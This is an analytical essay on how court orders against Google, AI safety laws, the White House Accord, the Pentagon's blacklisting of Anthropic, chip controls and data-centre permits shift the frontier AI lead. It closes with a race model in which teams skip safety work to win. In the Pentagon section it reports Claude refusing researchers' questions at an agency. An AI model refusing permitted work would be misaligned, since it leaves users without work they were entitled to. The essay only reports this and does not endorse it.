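- From its index of the web, Google must share a list of pages with their addresses, the dates when it first saw and last visited each one, a spam score and a few other labels.
- From its records of users, it must share the data behind two of its systems, called GLUE and RankEmbed, which help it judge what people want when they search. It must do this at least twice over the life of the judgment.

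Google keeps its algorithms, ranking signals and trained language models. A competitor may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertisements or a chatbot, and may not share it without permission.

Google must also *syndicate* its search results, which means supplying them to competitors to show their own users. In the first year, a competitor can get results for up to 40 percent of its American searches. The share then falls over five years, to push competitors to build their own search engines. The service covers only searches by human users, so an AI agent that runs fifty searches by itself to finish a task probably couldn't use it.

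To qualify for any of this, a company has to meet security standards, pose no risk to American national security and show every year that it still plans to compete. Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble qualifying. The national security condition could exclude Chinese developers.

It isn't yet clear how useful the results will be to AI companies. Chatbots often rely on *grounding*, which means basing their answers on search results they read. The committee of experts overseeing the remedies told Mehta that Google could supply results to AI companies while blocking their use for grounding, according to Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026). If he accepts that arrangement, OpenAI could show Google's results beside ChatGPT's answers but couldn't use them to write the answers, where they would help most.

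The process is also slow. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, Mehta was concerned about continuing delays in the preparations for sharing data and results, according to Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026). Nearly a year had passed since his judgment, which is a long time in an industry where the best model usually keeps its lead for only a few weeks.

### The appeals

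Both sides have appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington will hear their appeals in January 2027. It will hear the Federal Trade Commission's appeal in its case against Meta the same month (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Google wants the court to overturn both the finding of monopolisation and the duty to help its rivals. It argues that it earned its dominance (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*).

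The government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision that let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that unless Google is banned from paying to be the default, it can use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy new defaults (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). Several rivals, academics and advocacy groups support them, arguing that the present remedies leave Google able to dominate AI as well as search (Koenig, *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*, 2026).

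A ban on payments might not reduce Google's profits, at least at first. An expert witness revealed at the original trial that Google gives Apple 36 percent of the revenue from searches in Apple's Safari browser. So Google keeps $64 of every $100 in revenue. If a court banned the payments, Google would be better off as long as it lost less than 36 percent of that revenue.

How a ban on payments for default placement would affect Google depends mostly on Apple. If Apple kept Google as the default without payment, few people would switch, and Google would have billions of dollars more to spend on chips. If Apple chose another default, Google could lose most of its searches on iPhones and iPads. Google once estimated that loss at 60 to 80 percent. Apple could also replace Google with a chatbot, and then OpenAI or Anthropic might gain more from the ban than any search engine.

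### The advertising case

Google's second case concerns the software that places advertisements on other companies' websites. A publisher such as a newspaper uses an *ad server* to manage its advertising space and an *ad exchange* to auction that space to advertisers. Google owns the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading ad exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets, mainly by tying the two products together.

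The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that decides its auctions and, if this failed to restore competition, sell the rest of DFP. She refused on 2 September 2026. The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* gives her main reasons. Under a 2001 appeals court ruling against Microsoft, a break-up requires a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Brinkema found that lawful causes, such as Google's investment and the demand from its search advertisers, had contributed a great deal to the monopoly. The government also had not identified a buyer who could run AdX, which depends on Google systems with more than 100 million lines of code. Moving products of similar size has taken five to eight years, whereas Google could carry out the conduct remedies within 15 months.

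Those remedies end the tie between AdX and DFP. Google must let AdX bid through rival ad servers and through Prebid, an open-source auction system, and it must let publishers set different minimum prices for different exchanges. It must also give publishers more data about their auctions. A monitor with access to Google's staff and source code will check compliance. The order will apply worldwide for six years.

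The Department of Justice (2026) calls this "substantial relief" and credits its lawyers with getting Google's executives to offer new concessions while testifying. The department has an interest in describing the result as a victory, but the remedies go further than telling Google to stop. Brinkema also rejected Google's argument that ending a monopoly was not a proper aim for her order.

The order has not taken full effect. In October the Justice Department and Google disagreed about how much time Google should get to make the changes and who should monitor it, according to Koenig's *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight* (2026). Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported in mid-November that they were still working through the final judgment and that Google intended to appeal.

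Europe could still force a break-up of Google. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in 2025 over its advertising technology and believes only a sale of part of the business would fix the problem. Fines alone make little difference to a company of Alphabet's size. In a separate European case over search advertisements on other websites, an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended overturning a judgment that had annulled a €1.49 billion fine. If Google eventually had to pay the full fine, it would equal about three days of Alphabet's capital spending in 2026.

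### What the orders do to Alphabet's position in AI

The advertising order reduces Google's profit only slightly. The government's own expert estimated that one part of it, the freedom to set different minimum prices, would cut AdX's fee from 20 percent of each sale to about 16.6 percent. Google's whole business of selling advertisements on other companies' sites brought in about $30 billion in 2024. If advertisers spent that much through AdX each year, the lower fee would cost Google about $1 billion a year. Alphabet plans to spend about 200 times that on data centres and equipment in 2026. Google would also lose some sales to rival exchanges, but its total loss would have to be many times larger before DeepMind had to give up chips.

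| Input | What the courts ordered | What Google keeps | Likely effect on the AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising profit | An end to the AdX tie and to Google's pricing rules | AdX, DFP and search advertising | Very small |
| Search data | Sharing of index and user data, and syndicated results | Its algorithms, ranking signals and models | Small, and delayed |
| Distribution | One-year contracts and no forced bundling of Gemini | Chrome, Android and the right to pay for placement | More openings for rival chatbots |
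| Stakes in AI companies | No sale | Its shares in Anthropic | None |

Sharing search data could make ChatGPT better at finding a restaurant or yesterday's news. It would do much less to help a model write software or design experiments, which matter more for transformative AI. The distribution rules have a similar limit. They may win Google's rivals more users, but Anthropic reached the frontier without default placement on phones.

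The success of OpenAI and other AI companies probably helped Google avoid harsher remedies, including a breakup. Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. He pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars going to companies whose products threaten traditional search. Brinkema also emphasised how AI was changing the advertising market. However, Mehta said he was prepared to revisit a payment ban if his remedies failed to restore competition.

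### The proposal to separate DeepMind

Separating DeepMind from Google is the breakup that would affect the AI lead most directly, but neither case asked for it. In April 2024, Hauke Hillebrandt proposed that regulators consider breaking up Google DeepMind. He wanted them to review both Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind and the 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, which he argued had reduced competition for researchers and resources and left outside partners with fewer laboratories to work with.

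Hillebrandt cites a paper by economists at Imperial College London that names Google DeepMind as a company regulators could "unmerge". He also cites Vipra and Korinek, who consider splitting AI companies by function as a last resort. As evidence that a separation can work, he cites Facebook's sale of the image library Giphy, which British regulators ordered, and its spin-off of Kustomer, a maker of customer-service software. DeepMind's leaders once sought more independence from Google.

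Giphy and Kustomer are weak precedents for splitting off DeepMind. Facebook had owned each for only a few years and hadn't built its main products around them. The CMA began examining the Giphy deal within weeks of its completion, and it normally has only four months after a merger becomes public to open a full investigation. Google, by contrast, has owned DeepMind for nearly 13 years and has merged it with Brain.

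An American court would also be hard to persuade. DeepMind had nothing to do with the contracts for default search or with the tie between AdX and DFP, so the government could not show the causal connection that the Microsoft ruling requires. Brinkema refused to separate even the products at the centre of the violation, though Google had acquired both. Splitting off DeepMind would probably need a new case about AI itself, or a new law.

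### Would a split make the race worse?

Readers of Hillebrandt's post disagreed with him mostly about risk. One thought that a separation would add a competitor, because Google would rebuild Google Brain and soon be racing DeepMind. This reader also thought that a larger group of developers would find it harder to agree to slow down. Another reader answered that large technology companies care less about AI risk than the laboratories do and push them to go faster, so DeepMind and OpenAI could reach an understanding more easily than Google and Microsoft could.

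Whether a split would add a competitor depends on what each side took with it. If, at the end of 2025, a court had divided DeepMind's compute evenly between DeepMind and a new Google laboratory, each would have had about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, less than Meta. By the rough formula used earlier, halving a laboratory's compute sets it back about 3¼ months, so both laboratories could have ended up behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

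But Alphabet owns far more chips than DeepMind uses. It could rent DeepMind as much compute as DeepMind had before the split, as it already rents compute to Anthropic, and build a second laboratory with chips it now uses for other things. That would add a competitor at the frontier once Google had hired enough researchers. To predict how a split would affect the race, a court would therefore have to examine the supply contracts, which would matter more than who owned the shares.

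Another objection was that competition enforcement itself discourages cooperation. After a case that destroyed billions of dollars in value, companies would hesitate to let their executives meet, for fear of another case. A reply in the same discussion was that laboratories had joined up with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to compete harder, so there was little cooperation to lose. But companies that compete hard on products may still want to agree on a few safety measures. However, the objection also applies to enforcement in general, and Google has already been through two large cases without being split up.

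The best argument against splitting off DeepMind is that Google's advertising profit can fund years of research that earns nothing, while a separate laboratory would have to find customers or investors quickly. It might release models sooner, or take military and business contracts that Google would have turned down. DeepMind's early years at Google, when it earned little, fit this argument.

Google has been a much less patient owner since the release of ChatGPT led it to merge its laboratories. Investors are also far more generous than they were in 2014, as Anthropic's fundraising shows, so an independent DeepMind could probably have paid for its research too. Its investors would have expected products in return, however. The difference in commercial pressure between a DeepMind inside Google and one outside it therefore looks much smaller than it did when Hillebrandt wrote.

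Some readers suspected that the proposal used consumer protection as a pretext for weakening DeepMind. Hillebrandt answered that he had only called for more study of the idea and had looked at it from several angles. He thought a break-up might benefit consumers in the usual way but was unsure whether it would raise or lower the risk from AI. He also suggested that it might be more elegant than a pause in AI development, which would certainly harm consumers to some extent. This is a reasonable defence of studying a break-up, but it does not show that one should be carried out.

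### What happened to Bell Labs and Microsoft

Hillebrandt's post also passes on a historical argument against breaking up Google. AT&T's telephone monopoly, the Bell System, funded Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor and founded information theory. According to the argument, Bell Labs died after the government broke up the monopoly, and American telecommunications fell behind China's Huawei. The comparison is natural because DeepMind is a similar laboratory with a similar source of money. But the government intervened against the Bell System twice, and economists have studied both interventions.

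The first was a settlement in 1956, which left the Bell System whole but made it license its 7,820 existing patents to American companies without royalties. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents that Bell did not own. In a 2017 version of the study, they estimated that innovation building on Bell's patents rose by 17 percent in the first five years, mainly because of young and small companies. All of the increase came from outside telecommunications equipment. Inside that industry, Bell was still the main buyer and supplier, so competitors could use its inventions but had hardly anyone to sell to.

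Mehta's data-sharing order resembles the 1956 Bell settlement, since both leave the monopolist intact but make it share something it owns. If the comparison holds, the shared data might do little for rival search engines, which still face Google's paid defaults, and more for products in markets Google doesn't control, which could include chatbots. But the effect is likely to be smaller than in Bell's case, because Bell had to license its inventions, while Google keeps its algorithms and models.

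AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in the 1984 break-up of the Bell System. Watzinger and Schnitzer, in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 percent afterwards. The increase came from companies with no connection to the Bell System. This is good evidence that breaking up a monopoly doesn't have to slow an industry down.

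The break-up didn't end Bell Labs' research either, at least not quickly. AT&T kept most of the laboratory. In 1985 Steven Chu and his colleagues there used lasers to cool atoms, work that later won him a Nobel Prize, and a few years afterwards Yann LeCun's group built neural networks that read handwritten digits. The serious decline came after AT&T chose to spin off its equipment business, Lucent, in 1996. Lucent took most of Bell Labs with it, had to fund the research from its own sales, and cut it heavily when the telecommunications boom collapsed after 2000.

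Patents are a poor measure of basic science, so basic research at Bell Labs may still have declined despite the 19 percent increase. Fast growth elsewhere in the industry could have hidden the loss of research that no smaller company would fund. The Lucent spin-off is a closer parallel for DeepMind than the 1984 breakup of AT&T, because it separated the laboratory from the telephone profits that had supported it. Lucent's later problems give some support to the worry about DeepMind's funding, although they had many causes besides the separation.

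Microsoft's case ended without a break-up. A judge ordered the company split in two in 2000, but an appeals court reversed the order the next year while upholding the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. Under the settlement that followed, Microsoft had to share technical information with competitors and stop punishing computer makers that promoted rival software. Hillebrandt's post wrongly describes the settlement as a limit on Microsoft's profits from Windows, but it is right that Microsoft recovered and later helped to build OpenAI.

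Conduct remedies can still affect a company in ways not specified in the orders. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the antitrust case had distracted Microsoft and cost it the market for phone software, which Google's Android won. He had reason to blame the government for his own company's mistakes, and his claim can't be tested. If he was even partly right, the Google cases could have their greatest effect by making Alphabet's managers more cautious while the company is under court scrutiny. Google's four releases in seven weeks, soon after Brinkema's ruling, show no sign of such caution so far.

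## Safety rules, government contracts, chips and power supply

Governments also change the companies' ranking through policies outside competition law. Safety rules add costs and delays, contracts bring in revenue, and chip controls and power permits affect how much compute a company can get. In 2026 the American government used a contracting ban and an export control against one company, Anthropic, which gives some evidence of how such measures affect a frontier developer.

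### Who has to follow the safety rules

Most safety rules for frontier AI apply only above a threshold, because legislators want to cover a handful of developers without covering thousands of other companies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ calculations but reserves some of its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use a $500 million revenue threshold.

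These thresholds cover quite different companies. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Training a model with 10²⁵ calculations would then take

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds of chip time,

or about 7 million hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that costs $21 million, and California's 10²⁶ would cost $210 million. A start-up can raise $21 million long before it has $500 million in revenue. Epoch AI estimated that the French developer Mistral crossed the European line in 2024 with its Mistral Large 2 model, when its sales were tiny beside Google's.

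Compute thresholds can also miss a capable company that trails the leader. The model size and amount of training data that DeepSeek published suggest that it trained its 2024 model V3 with only about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below both thresholds.

A revenue threshold, by contrast, can exempt a company that develops dangerous models but earns little. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so Alphabet's advertising sales are enough to cover DeepMind. If a court split DeepMind off and it had little revenue at first, the heavier duties would no longer apply to it, even though its models would be just as dangerous. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything, could also train a frontier model and stay below the threshold.

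### How safety rules change the lead

A rule that covers only the largest developers puts a burden on them that their smaller rivals avoid. The expense matters little to a company like Alphabet, but delay could matter. If a law made Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wait four weeks for outside testers before releasing a model, their order would stay about the same, but a smaller developer outside the law would gain four weeks on all three. The gain would be in released models only, since the leaders could keep doing research with a finished model while they waited.

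A rule that covers everyone tends to favour large companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs lawyers, testers and secure computers whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 4 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but about 0.025 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the October 2026 rate.

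The best-known evidence for this second effect comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors that supplied tools such as advertising trackers and visitor counters. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using about 15 percent fewer vendors for EU visitors, and they were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Market concentration, measured by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares, rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

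The study is good evidence that a rule meant to restrain large technology companies can strengthen them, at least for a while. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, though, and persisted only among advertising vendors. The privacy law also had no revenue threshold to protect small vendors. The immediate cause was that websites chose to keep the vendors they trusted, since they could get into trouble for what their vendors did with data.

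That last mechanism could carry over to AI. A bank that fears liability for a chatbot's mistakes might prefer a developer with a long safety report and a large legal department, even if the law exempts the smaller developer it would otherwise have chosen. But this effect would mostly change competition behind the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all write safety reports, so the study gives little reason to expect safety rules to change which of them leads.

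### The charge that developers want a barrier to entry

Critics say that the leading developers ask for safety rules because compliance would be a *barrier to entry*, something that makes it harder for new companies to join a market. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing *regulatory capture*, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has also called the developers' safety campaign a way to lock out competitors through compliance costs, and the article makes the same charge itself.

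Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks by pointing to the $500 million threshold in California's law, which Anthropic had supported because it exempted smaller companies. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. The second point is weaker because it doesn't apply to start-ups that train their own frontier models and compete with Anthropic.

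The developers' record is also evidence against the charge. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in 2024. If safety rules were a useful barrier to competitors, they should have welcomed it. But companies can change their strategy as they grow, and AI Central notes that OpenAI had dropped its opposition to California's safety bills by September 2026.

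A company's motives for supporting a rule are hard to establish, and knowing them wouldn't help much, since a selfish company can support a good rule. A more useful question is who would enter the market without the rule. Paperwork costing $20 million is a low barrier compared with the billions of dollars a new frontier developer needs for compute. A licence that officials could refuse or delay, or a duty to insure against catastrophes, would be a much higher barrier.

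### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company should have four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and deployment, including for dangerous abilities and for hacking that nobody intended
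- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

Some critics think the accord does too little. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution argues that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). A former official of the US committee on foreign investment objects to the accord's wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can enforce them. The accord uses "will" only in the promise to meet regularly and set standards, and competition law makes such meetings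 risky for the companies unless they get an exemption.

AI Central thinks the accord favors the signers too much. It says the 308-word accord has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and that every frontier developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. The accord also says that it "may make sense to codify" the steps into law. If Congress did so, the six companies would have helped write a rule they already met, while smaller developers and those that release open-weight models would have to set up the teams, evaluations and oversight from scratch.

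The accord binds nobody, so it imposes no costs on newcomers and for now has almost no effect on which company leads. The second criticism is a prediction about a future law, and its accuracy would depend on whether that law had a revenue threshold like California's.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government contract can help a developer by bringing in money and reassuring other customers. Exclusion from government contracts takes away that income and worries other customers, and the developer can also lose the business of every company that works for the same government.

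The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, initially divided its AI work among several companies. In July 2025 it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Anthropic's Claude was for a time the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network, according to *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026).

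Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed early in 2026 over what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make Anthropic provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later he instead declared the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label the government had previously kept for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

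Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, with different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic under the first law. She called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" and found that officials had punished the company for criticising them. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

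The two rulings differed on intent. Lin read the law in her case as requiring a bad motive, such as a plan to sabotage the product, and found none. The appeals court decided that the law in its case requires only a reasonable concern that a supplier might limit something the military needs. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that satisfied the court: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law in the appeals case also required malicious intent.

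The exclusion therefore remains in force. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, contractors may have to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products in covered defence work, and remove them if they do. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

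Anthropic's competitors took over its military work. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* lists eight companies with agreements for classified networks. Besides the four in the title, they are Amazon, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet released a model. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). In September it expected to finish moving its classified work by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Google also did well in ordinary office work, since Gemini was already on the Pentagon's general AI portal when ChatGPT and Grok joined it at the end of August.

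### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

In court filings in March, Anthropic's executives said they expected the Pentagon's blacklisting to lose the company more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. They thought other customers' reactions could bring the damage to several billion dollars in 2026. One partner had already switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, ending a hoped-for $100 million in sales. A financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers had written to Anthropic with concerns.

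Anthropic's revenue still grew 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, to $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. The executives had also warned that investors would lose confidence, but Anthropic had no trouble selling its shares to the public in November.

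None of this measures what the exclusion cost Anthropic, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without it. Growth slowed in the third quarter, which thezvi blames on disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI. That explanation seems more likely than the dispute, which had begun two quarters earlier. Lin's earlier order suspending the government's measures during the case probably also limited the damage. Anthropic wrote the March forecasts to persuade a judge that it needed urgent help, so it had an incentive to describe the worst case.

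Even the worst case would have changed the lead very little. If Anthropic had lost $3 billion a year that it would otherwise have spent on compute, it would have had about 3 percent less compute, since its five largest computing contracts average $103 billion a year. That is a setback of about four days by the rough formula used earlier.

The much larger danger was that Anthropic would lose its suppliers. When Hegseth announced the designation, he said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic depends on them for chips and cloud services. If the government had enforced the designation that broadly and the courts had allowed it, Anthropic could have lost most of its compute and fallen out of the leading group. Instead, Amazon and Google committed billions more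 to Anthropic in April.

Losing military sales therefore barely affects a company with such a large private business, but being cut off from its suppliers could force it to close. The ruling also affects other developers, because under the appeals court's reading, an American company can become a supply-chain risk by limiting how the military uses its models. Those developers might respond by asking for fewer limits, although several of the companies that signed agreements have said their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

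### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls reduce the compute available to every Chinese developer but do not directly reduce the amount available to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They therefore protect the American lead but have little effect on which American company is ahead.

On the Institute for Progress's estimate, America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute is worth 13 months. If looser controls let Chinese developers double their compute, the ratio would fall to eight and the lead to

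13 × log(8) ÷ log(16) = 9¾ months.

Distillation would reduce both figures, and chip controls can't prevent it. Some of the best evidence that the controls work comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls backfire by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. He has a financial interest in selling more chips, but the effect he describes is real, and a control that helps for three years could matter less after ten. The US government has also wavered on the controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

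Chip sales to China can also slightly affect competition among American developers. While chips are scarce, a chip sold to China is one that an American developer can't have. If these sales left a laboratory that uses only Nvidia chips with 10 percent less compute, it would fall back by about two weeks. Alphabet would lose less because it has its own chips. Strict controls therefore help xAI and OpenAI slightly more than they help Alphabet's DeepMind.

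An export control can also directly affect a single American developer. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The administration said users might get around the models' safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic and the government agreed on new safeguards within a few weeks, and the government lifted the restrictions.

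A company whose best model is off the market for a few weeks can lose its place in the public rankings. Anthropic kept its researchers, chips and trained models, so the episode probably hurt its sales and some customers' trust more than its progress. But a government that can withdraw a company's best model at short notice can change the public rankings more than either of the court orders against Google can.

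### Power and data-centre permits

A developer with money and chips still needs a site with enough power. New data centres can require hundreds of megawatts, and grid operators have to check whether the lines and power stations can meet that demand before they approve a connection. Local governments decide on land, water and air pollution. Any of these approvals can take longer than construction.

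Texas has attracted many of the largest projects because it has cheap land and plenty of power. OpenAI's first Stargate data centre is in Abilene, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced sites in the state and Google announced $40 billion of investment there. A 2025 state law, SB 6, requires new electricity users that need 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere, because developers had been applying in several places for a project they meant to build once. Texas later paused grid approvals.

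A pause favours companies that already have approval. A company with a finished connection can fill its site with newer chips, while a rival at the back of the queue has to wait or look elsewhere. Waiting can put a developer far behind because everyone else keeps growing. If its compute would normally grow 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world total, six months without any new capacity would leave it with about 55 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. By the rough formula, that would set it back 2.8 months. If only a third of its new capacity was in Texas, the setback would be about three weeks.

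Alphabet is better protected than most because it has data centres in many states and countries, and in December 2025 it agreed to buy Intersect, which develops power plants and data centres together. OpenAI and Anthropic also spread their risk by renting from several suppliers, but those suppliers may face the same queue. A young company that has put everything into one large Texas site would suffer most.

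Companies willing to take legal risks over permits can also build faster. xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, about four months after starting work, and ran it partly on gas turbines brought in by trailer. Environmental groups said it lacked the required air permits. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, a year after the site opened, so a developer that had waited for its permit would have lost much of that year.

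How much any of this has changed the lead mostly has to be inferred. Developers rarely disclose which sites are late, and a company that can't build in Texas can build in another state or rent capacity, usually at a higher price.

| Policy | Whom it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules with a $500 million revenue line | Smaller developers, slightly | Weak: the laws are new, and the effect follows mainly from who is exempt |
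| Safety rules that cover small developers too | The largest companies | Moderate for web technology, where the effect mostly faded within a year; weak for frontier AI |
| The White House Accord | Nobody yet; the signers, if Congress turned it into law without an exemption | Weak: the claim is a forecast |
| Exclusion from military contracts | Google, OpenAI and xAI over Anthropic, slightly | Good that Anthropic kept growing; weak on how much it lost |
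| A ban on suppliers dealing with a developer | All of that developer's rivals, by a wide margin | Good on Anthropic's dependence; no such ban has taken full effect |
| Chip export controls | American developers over Chinese ones | Moderate on direction, weak on the number of months |
| Export controls on one company's models | That company's rivals, for as long as the controls last | Good that Anthropic's models left the market; weak on lasting effects |
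| Limits on power and data-centre permits | Companies with approved sites, many locations or their own power | Weak: few public figures on delays at individual companies |

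## How rivalry affects safety

Most of the policies in the last three sections would change the lead by weeks or a few months. Whether that makes a catastrophe more likely depends on how a developer behaves when a rival is close behind. Economists and political scientists have built several models of this. Many build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams that can get ahead by skipping safety work.

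### A race between teams

In the model, each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. The team doesn't care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

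Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team will win, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Call the gap in capability between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, and would then have a working AI with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If the runner-up holds back, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. Holding back is at least as good for it when

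*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ *e*), or complete safety if the gap is larger than the enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of a disaster is 60 percent.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the chance of a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because each team is less likely to win anyway and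 so expects to lose less by cutting safety.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses *s* = *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Number of teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
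| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
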